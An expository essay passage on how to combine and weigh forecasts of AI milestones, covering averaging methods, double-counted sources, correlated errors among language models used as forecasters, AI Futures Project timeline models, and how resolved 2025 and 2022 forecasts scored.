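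Part of the payment depended on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. This is a sensible way to reward people when nobody will know the true answer until 2100, but it gives them a reason to think about the consensus. Organisers who use it should collect people's own forecasts before asking them to predict anyone else's.

A few friends could run a smaller version in an afternoon. One tournament participant suggested teams of three to five people. The friends would agree on a definition, send their blind forecasts to someone outside the group, and discuss their reasons on a call without mentioning dates. They would then revise their forecasts, reveal the dates, and revise again. Nobody has tested whether this improves forecasts of AI milestones, but it would avoid the week-long wait for a reply.

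### Mean, median and weights

Once a forecaster has collected several forecasts, they still have to decide how to combine them, and common methods can give very different dates. Suppose three people give the following chances that a milestone will have arrived:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
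| C | 1% | 5% | 12% | 28% | 50% |
| Mean | 20% | 45% | 56% | 68% | 79% |

The three forecasts have medians of about 2031, 2035 and 2070. The median of those dates is 2035 and the mean is 2045. If you instead average the forecasts' probabilities that the milestone arrives by each year, the average reaches 50% around 2037.

If C becomes more sceptical about the years after 2040 and moves their median to 2100, the mean of the medians rises to 2055, but the other two results don't change. If C thinks the milestone will probably never arrive, C has no median, so the medians can't be averaged. Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem because even a small chance of arrival can be included in the average. It also keeps the tails, so someone planning for an early or a very late arrival can see how likely the group thinks it is.

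Another option is to take the median probability for each year. This protects against a careless or extreme answer, but here it would reproduce B's forecast exactly and discard everything A and C know, which seems wasteful with three thoughtful forecasters. The median is probably the better choice when there are three hundred anonymous forecasters, some of whom may have misread the question.

A plain average is too cautious when people have separate evidence. It would combine the 60% and 70% from the earlier example into 65% instead of 78%. Some forecasting groups therefore push their averages away from 50%. This seems risky for AI milestones, because most forecasters rely on the same few trends, so pushing the average would count the same evidence several times.

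Unequal weights make sense if there is good evidence that some people forecast better than others, but such evidence is scarce for long-range questions. The organisers of the 2020 thread weighted its 14 forecasts by readers' votes. Readers may vote for a well-written comment, or for one they already agree with, so these weights could reintroduce the prevailing opinion. Expertise isn't a safe guide either. Clarke was glad that his respondents gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because the researchers aren't professional forecasters and many gave inconsistent answers.

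Averaging forecasts also requires checking that they're all about the same event. Participants in the 2020 thread each used their own definition of human-level AI. The organisers found this useful for bringing out disagreements, but it means the average of those forecasts isn't a date for any particular milestone.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that adding more forecasts of the same kind improves accuracy little. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined a combined forecast of weekly COVID-19 cases in the United States. Its error was 66% of a simple baseline's error, while the best single model's was 67%. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the figure would have been about 3%. A forecaster with time to read one more AI forecast should therefore look for one that uses a different method or different data, even if its author is slightly less accurate than the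 well-known forecasters.

### Counting the same forecast twice

Published forecasts often incorporate other forecasts. One person spent about 40 hours estimating when transformative AI would arrive and posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum with every weight stated. Their own model made up 20% of the final answer, and other people's forecasts and models made up the remaining 80%, half of which was adjusted for likely biases.

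Someone who finds this forecast alongside Cotra's and Davidson's might average the three, thinking that each gets a third of the weight. The table shows what they would really be averaging:

| Ingredient | Share of the published forecast | Share of the three-way average |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's numbers | 16% | 39% |
| Davidson's numbers | 16% | 39% |
| The author's version of Davidson's model | 24% | 8% |
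| AI Impacts' 2016 survey | 8% | 3% |
| Individual forecasters, including Kokotajlo | 16% | 5% |
| The author's own model | 20% | 7% |

The third forecast mostly repeats the first two, and the author's own thinking nearly disappears from the combination. The solution is to include only what each source adds. That is easy here because the author reported both the forecast from their own model, about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and the forecast from the full mixture, about 40%. Someone who already has Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts should include the 20% forecast rather than the 40% one. The 20% forecast still isn't fully independent, since the author's model partly relied on a version of Cotra's framework with different numbers.

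If a forecaster publishes a combined forecast and its weights but not their own estimate, a reader can try to calculate that estimate. Suppose the published forecast is 40%, with 80% of the weight on other sources that average 45%. Those sources contribute 36 points, so the forecaster's own estimate contributes 4 points, and dividing by its 20% weight gives 20%. But if the forecaster rounded the published number from 41% to 40%, their own estimate was 25%. Dividing by 20% makes any error in the published number five times larger, so it's much better to ask the forecaster.

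A commenter also noticed that the author deferred heavily on the date but hardly at all on whether AGI would transform the world. The author gave a 57% chance that it would not, while believing that most other people would say about 10%. The author explained that the 57% was meant to be an independent view, with deference coming in later. That is reasonable, but readers can easily lose track when a forecast mixes independent estimates and deference in several places. It's simpler to estimate every parameter independently and defer once, on the final date.

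When sources don't state their weights, the forecaster can note what each one cites and whom its author works with, group forecasts that share a model or an author, and give each group equal weight. This method is crude because forecasts in the same group may contain some separate evidence, but it avoids giving an idea more weight each time somebody repeats it.

### Language models as forecasters

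Language models can't make a blind forecast of a well-known AI milestone because they have learned from published forecasts, and telling them to ignore what they have read probably doesn't help. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested a similar instruction with nine models and 470 Metaculus questions. It told the models to use only knowledge from before a certain date, then compared their accuracy on questions that resolved before their training data ended with their accuracy on questions that resolved afterward. The instruction should have made the two groups equally hard, but it didn't. A model that can't ignore an outcome it has read about probably can't ignore a famous median either, although the experiment didn't test this.

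Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried a more direct instruction against anchoring. They tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt told the model to make sure its prediction was "not influenced by initial values or assumptions" and to focus only on the evidence. The Brier score with this prompt was 0.001 worse than with the basic prompt, which is no real difference.

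The instruction did move the models' forecasts closer to 50%. The average distance was 11.9 percentage points, the smallest for any prompt, compared with 13.4 for the basic one. Perhaps the warning about initial values led to less confident forecasts in general. Asking for the historical frequency of similar events seemed to help slightly, but only in the simpler of two analyses. In a second round, which included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no prompt reliably improved accuracy.

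These results don't settle whether such prompts reduce anchoring, because the questions didn't include a misleading number that could have anchored the models. The models are also old now, and newer ones may follow such prompts better.

### Asking several models

Asking models from different companies doesn't help much either. Spiro gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of forecasts, the three are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasts. Spiro gives 1.3. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the answers, but removing the most suspicious 27% of questions left the correlation at 0.78.

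This probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro measured each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two people who had never met and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they would have the same error on each question. The lower range he cites for people comes from earlier research, so a fairer comparison would use the correlation between individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

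*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models make similar mistakes, more so if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. So a forecaster who picks the three best models may get three that are unusually alike. Asking one model repeatedly has limits too. In an experiment described in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), taking the median of 30 answers from the same model helped weak models a lot and the strongest not at all.

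A model whose forecasts differ from the others' can be worth adding even if it is less accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested combinations of five forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained specifically for forecasting differed more. The best combination used the specially trained model twice and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 once each. Grok 4 was the third most accurate by itself, yet leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1.

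Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, and they don't give confidence intervals, so the exact numbers may not hold up. The questions were about events a few months away, such as whether a politician would announce a campaign. All five models were presumably trained on the same forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so their answers about that date could easily be more alike than their answers to these questions.

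### Whether the models' errors have reached people

If many people consult the same models, their forecasts could become correlated even when nobody reads anyone else's. Spiro looked for this among Metaculus users, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He compared the community's forecast on each question from just before November with the first one after 1 February 2023, and checked whether it had moved towards the answers the three models later gave.

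The community's forecast had moved towards the models' answer, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models and the community might both have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro controlled for the direction of the actual outcome. With that control, the community moved only an extra 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between the models' answer and the community's original forecast, and the uncertainty range included zero.

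This is weak evidence that people weren't copying. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that it would have needed about 500 questions to detect it reliably. Metaculus users were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to trust the models' forecasts. At the second reading, ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. We can infer little from this result about forecasters in 2026, who have much better models and have had years to get used to consulting them.

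Spiro also compared errors by topic and found that people and models had a similar pattern on questions from before ChatGPT existed. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. The similarity disappeared on later questions, but the comparison covered only five topics and 60 later questions, so the change could be due to chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. If so, a model asked to check a forecaster's date may repeat the forecaster's mistake and make them more confident in it.

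An AI model is more useful once the forecaster has recorded a blind forecast and started reading other people's. The forecaster can ask it for the best arguments against their assumptions, then check the sources and decide whether the arguments hold. If they also want the model's own date for the milestone, they should count all the major models as one source and give it little or no extra weight, because the models were trained on other people's forecasts.

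Researchers could test the anti-anchoring prompt by adding a random date to the question. Half of the prompts would include "someone guessed 2031" and the other half "someone guessed 2070". Half of each group would also include the instruction to ignore initial values. If the instruction works, the forecasts from the 2031 and 2070 groups should differ less with it than without it.

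## How far AI forecasts differ and how they have scored

A wide range of dates can mean that forecasters disagree, or that each of them is unsure. Suppose two people expect a milestone in 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. If you average their distributions, the variance of the result is the average of their individual variances (25) plus the variance between their central dates (100). The total of 125 gives a standard deviation of about 11 years. Two people who both expect 2040, each with a standard deviation of 11 years, produce an equally wide average without disagreeing. When forecasters copy each other, their central dates move closer together, which mainly reduces the variance between those dates.

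Dates can also differ because people use different models, and one person can get two dates by switching models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published enough numbers to compare all of these reasons for its own authors.

### Two authors and one model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a replacement for the *AI 2027* forecast. Its first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model works roughly like this:

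1. Extend the trend in METR's time horizons, measured against effective compute instead of calendar time.
2. Choose the time horizon an automated coder would need, and work out how much effective compute that takes.
3. Project how fast the leading company's compute and research staff will grow, allowing for slower growth in later years.
4. Add the effect of AI speeding up the company's own research, which makes effective compute grow faster.
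5. Find the date when effective compute reaches the required amount, and repeat with many different parameter values.

Each author sets the uncertain parameters, such as the time horizon an automated coder needs and how much easier each doubling is than the last. The group admits that only some of these values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each author then adjusts the model's result by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. These adjustments widened the gap between their forecasts from about a year and a half to about two and a half years.

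Even the larger gap is small compared with either author's uncertainty. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085, a range of more than 57 years. Kokotajlo also reported that replacing the shrinking doublings with constant ones was enough on its own to delay the model's date for him by five years, to 2034. Changing that one doubtful assumption therefore moved the date more than switching from one author's estimates to the other's.

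The ranges are wider still for superintelligence, a later milestone that requires AI to be far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A forum commenter gives the 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges in the group's January 2026 forecasts as 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo (168 years) and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland (137 years). Kokotajlo's range is hard to reconcile with his statement in December that there was a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. To hold both views, he would have to give at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 but superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2195 or later. He might believe that, since progress can stall in the model, but the commenter may instead have reported the model's raw results rather than Kokotajlo's own view.

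The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder to mid-2028, partly because the group switched to METR's January version of the time horizons. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, reaching mid-2030 according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

| Median for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
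|---|---|---|---|
| Model's result, December 2025 | 2029 | Late 2030 | About 1.5 years |
| After judgement, December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 2.5 years |
| After judgement, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 2 years |

In August 2026 the group changed the model again, and its forecast dates became slightly earlier. It also clarified that it now assumes AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been ambiguous about this, and some authors had assumed the opposite, so the dates from before and after August may not be comparable. Anyone who expects regulation or voluntary pauses would need to add a delay to the new dates.

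Brendan Halstead joined as a third author for this update. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

One reader of the August update noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates weren't getting closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts was less than two and a half years away. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning", and a reply suggested that the two should discuss it more. Another reader preferred that forecasting groups keep a variety of views, without pressure to conform. It would be useful for Kokotajlo and Lifland to find out which parameter causes the gap, but readers would lose information if the two just agreed on a date in between.

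### Changing the model or only its inputs

Lifland's forecasts also differed by about five years between two models. With his median parameters, the simpler *AI 2027* model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder. The new model gave December 2031. The group estimated that about two of those five years came from new inputs, such as slower growth in compute and staff, and the other three from changes to how the model works. In the new model, AI speeds up research less before the milestone, and research depends on computing power for experiments as well as people to run them. The group concluded that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

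People can also put new inputs into an old model. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with biological anchors, using the superforecasters' answers from its 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the model then gave a 20% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% using Cotra's values. The median was about 2080, 40 years later than Cotra's own median at the time. The institute kept Cotra's estimate of how much compute the training requires, so the 2080 date still depends partly on her judgment.

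When the superforecasters directly estimated a date for "advanced AI", their median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a particular Atari game quickly. That's an easier milestone than transformative AI, so it could well arrive 20 years earlier.

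In a survey after the tournament that asked about harder milestones, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance by 2070 of cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. The direct forecast for transformative AI, which was far below the model's 35%, came from the same survey. The definition could explain part of that gap. The survey counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year, and AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did without causing that much growth.

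The direct answers weren't consistent either. Superforecasters gave 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070 but only 3% for the same growth rate by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. So we can't assume that a direct answer shows what someone really believes and that the model distorts it; both are rough attempts to turn vague beliefs into numbers.

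The institute also recorded how the spread changed while people exchanged forecasts and arguments. For the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' medians fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' medians rose by 35%. The experts' figure means little because only nine of them answered the question. The superforecasters moved closer to one another, even though they and the experts hardly persuaded each other. The superforecasters may have herded or learned from good arguments, since either would reduce the standard deviation.

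### Disagreement among AI researchers

The AI Impacts survey had far more respondents, who answered separately and used whatever method they liked. Its published curves average their probabilities, so the curves mix each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. Adamczewski separated the two by showing how individual answers vary. He combined the questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, which had produced such different dates, into one estimate. The median expert gave automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

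The experts disagreed widely around those medians. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. Researchers' answers also varied widely within each question. When they were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. For occupations, the range was 20 to 200 years.

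A few answers were so large that an average of the dates would be useless. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Even an average of probabilities can mislead. Adamczewski found that one large group of experts put the chance of automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100 near 0% and another put it near 100%, so an average in the middle describes almost nobody's opinion.

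This much disagreement makes it unlikely that all the researchers copied one number. It doesn't show that they worked independently, because people in each group could have copied one another, and the survey had no question about whom they relied on.

### When agreement between methods is extra evidence

The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. It argues that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", but acknowledges that all the methods have significant limitations.

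The argument depends heavily on the methods being independent. Suppose each method's forecast has an 80% chance of moving earlier if AGI is close, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Starting from even odds, seeing one forecast move earlier raises the probability that AGI is close to 67%. Seeing three independent forecasts move earlier raises it to 89%. But if the second and third moved only because they used the same data as the first, the probability stays at 67%.

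The methods in the review share data, readers or both:

| Method | Movement or estimate | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | From 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys | Respondents saw the same new AI systems as everyone else, and could read other forecasts |
| Metaculus | From about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 | Users can read the surveys, the models and METR's results |
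| Compute-based models | From around 2050 to around 2030 with newer data | Measurements of compute and algorithms that trend forecasters also use |
| Extending trends | Week-long projects in the late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 | METR's time horizons; the review's sources for the earlier date include the *AI 2027* forecast |
| Company spending | More than $300 billion a year | The companies that spend the most often make the boldest predictions |

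Teams in the persuasion tournament explicitly listed other people's opinions among their reasons for both earlier and later dates, and some argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. The review mentions an "independent European policy assessment", also published by RAND, that reached a similar conclusion from the same evidence.

The review acknowledges much of this. It says that the field has few independent models and modellers, and that corporate predictions and spending can reinforce each other instead of providing separate confirmation. Cotra and Kokotajlo gave feedback on the review, as did Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical that AI will transform the economy quickly. Language models drafted most of the text, which people then checked and revised. All this makes the review's agreement with well-known forecasts less informative, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

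RAND's claim still has some support. The AI Impacts respondents gave their 2047 date in 2023, more than a year before METR published its time horizons, so they can't have taken it from that trend. If METR's tests exaggerate progress, forecasts that extend its trend would have to change, but the 2023 survey wouldn't. However, ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and both the researchers and the people on forecasting platforms had seen it. Their agreement is some evidence that different people interpreted the same news similarly, but it is weaker support than agreement between people with different evidence would be.

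Kokotajlo made a similar claim about his own forecasts in August 2026. The AI Futures Project had been using time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It then added two other methods, one based on an AI company's revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave about the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident in it.

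A simplified version of the uplift method shows where the date comes from. It applies the trend-and-threshold formula to uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides:

time until the milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. These put the milestone 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, after August 2026, which is roughly May 2028. This matches his April median of mid-2028.

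But Kokotajlo's doubling time wasn't fully his own estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested about three and a half months, but he used five because he partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who both thought it was longer. With three and a half months, the formula gives about 15 months, or November 2027. The current uplift is also uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought the results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029.

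The uplift method has an advantage over time horizons because its forecast depends less on the threshold chosen. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of one month or 100 years. At four months per doubling, that choice changes the date by almost three and a half years.

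The three methods use different measurements, and Kokotajlo guessed the parameters without calculating the resulting dates in his head. The group also tried not to look at the results while choosing values, though Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. This makes the agreement between the three dates more convincing. But Kokotajlo knew his earlier medians when he chose all the parameters, and all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute growth, so all three dates will be too early if effective compute grows more slowly than projected.

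Kokotajlo also compared recent progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI continues to progress at 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. He saw this as another case of convergence. But the scenario was meant to represent his own view, so he was partly comparing progress with his own earlier forecast.

Other forecasters also compare their forecasts with the group's. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update first placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then reconsidered and found them close to Lifland's for two milestones. The commenter added that these views weren't very stable. Someone who later sees three similar forecasts may not realize that the commenter had the other two in mind.

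### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Nobody can score any of these dates yet, but some shorter-range forecasts have resolved. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made about AI at the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their views were far from typical, even among AI researchers. Cotra took part and came third.

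| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that included the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
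| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were quite good. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges included the outcome, close to the intended 80%. These ranges were much better calibrated than those in the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed. But fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The 906 ranges also cover only seven outcomes, so a single surprising outcome can fall outside a hundred of them.

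The biggest surprise was revenue, which was nearly double the median forecast. The survey gave forecasters a figure of $4.7 billion for the companies' annualised revenue, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. If the median forecaster started from the given figure, they expected 3.4-fold growth, whereas actual growth from the end of 2024 was about 4.8-fold. The whole error then comes from the outdated starting value, which made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and the underestimated growth, which made it too low by another factor of 1.4.

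Respondents could have made this mistake without seeing anyone else's forecasts, because they all received the same outdated number. So even a forecaster who follows a strict reading list should check the date of every measurement on it.

On FrontierMath, by contrast, the overall median makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final outcome, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors partly cancelled, much as errors do when independent forecasts are averaged, but here they differed because some people forecast before the announcement and others after it.

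People did less well on the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but most respondents underestimated how much AI could help people with little training create these weapons.

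Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate on the benchmarks. The later group averaged 0.059 and the earlier group −0.014, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference this small could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gives little reason to trust either group's date for human-level AI, especially since some people with late dates expect rapid progress on benchmarks but don't think it means much.

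### Resolved questions from the persuasion tournament

The 2022 tournament gives a longer test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions, including some about AI benchmarks, now have known outcomes. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

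Both groups expected too little progress in AI. According to the institute's figures, as reported by Longterm Wiki (a site that summarises other organisations' research), superforecasters gave AI developments that did happen an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. The average squared error on these questions must therefore be at least 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.57 for experts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

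Those scores cover only developments that happened, so they may make both groups look worse than they were. Someone who gives ten unlikely events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to occur, and will look like a poor forecaster if people count only that one. Someone who answered 100% to everything would also score well. But when most people in two differently chosen groups give low probabilities to the same developments, averaging their forecasts can't remove the error.

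The superforecasters' dates for advanced AI moved closer together during the tournament, and they gave the lower probabilities to AI progress that then happened. These results can't show that discussion made them overconfident in a shared mistake, because they may have been just as sceptical before they talked to one another.

The Epoch AI review can't isolate the effect of independence either, because it compares people by when they expect human-level AI, not by whether they had seen other people's forecasts. Comparing first and final forecasts on the tournament's resolved questions would come closer, since participants began by forecasting alone. Even then, changes in accuracy could come from four months of news or from many experts dropping out. The forecasts also ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and later developments could have surprised people just as much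 if they had never seen anyone else's forecasts.
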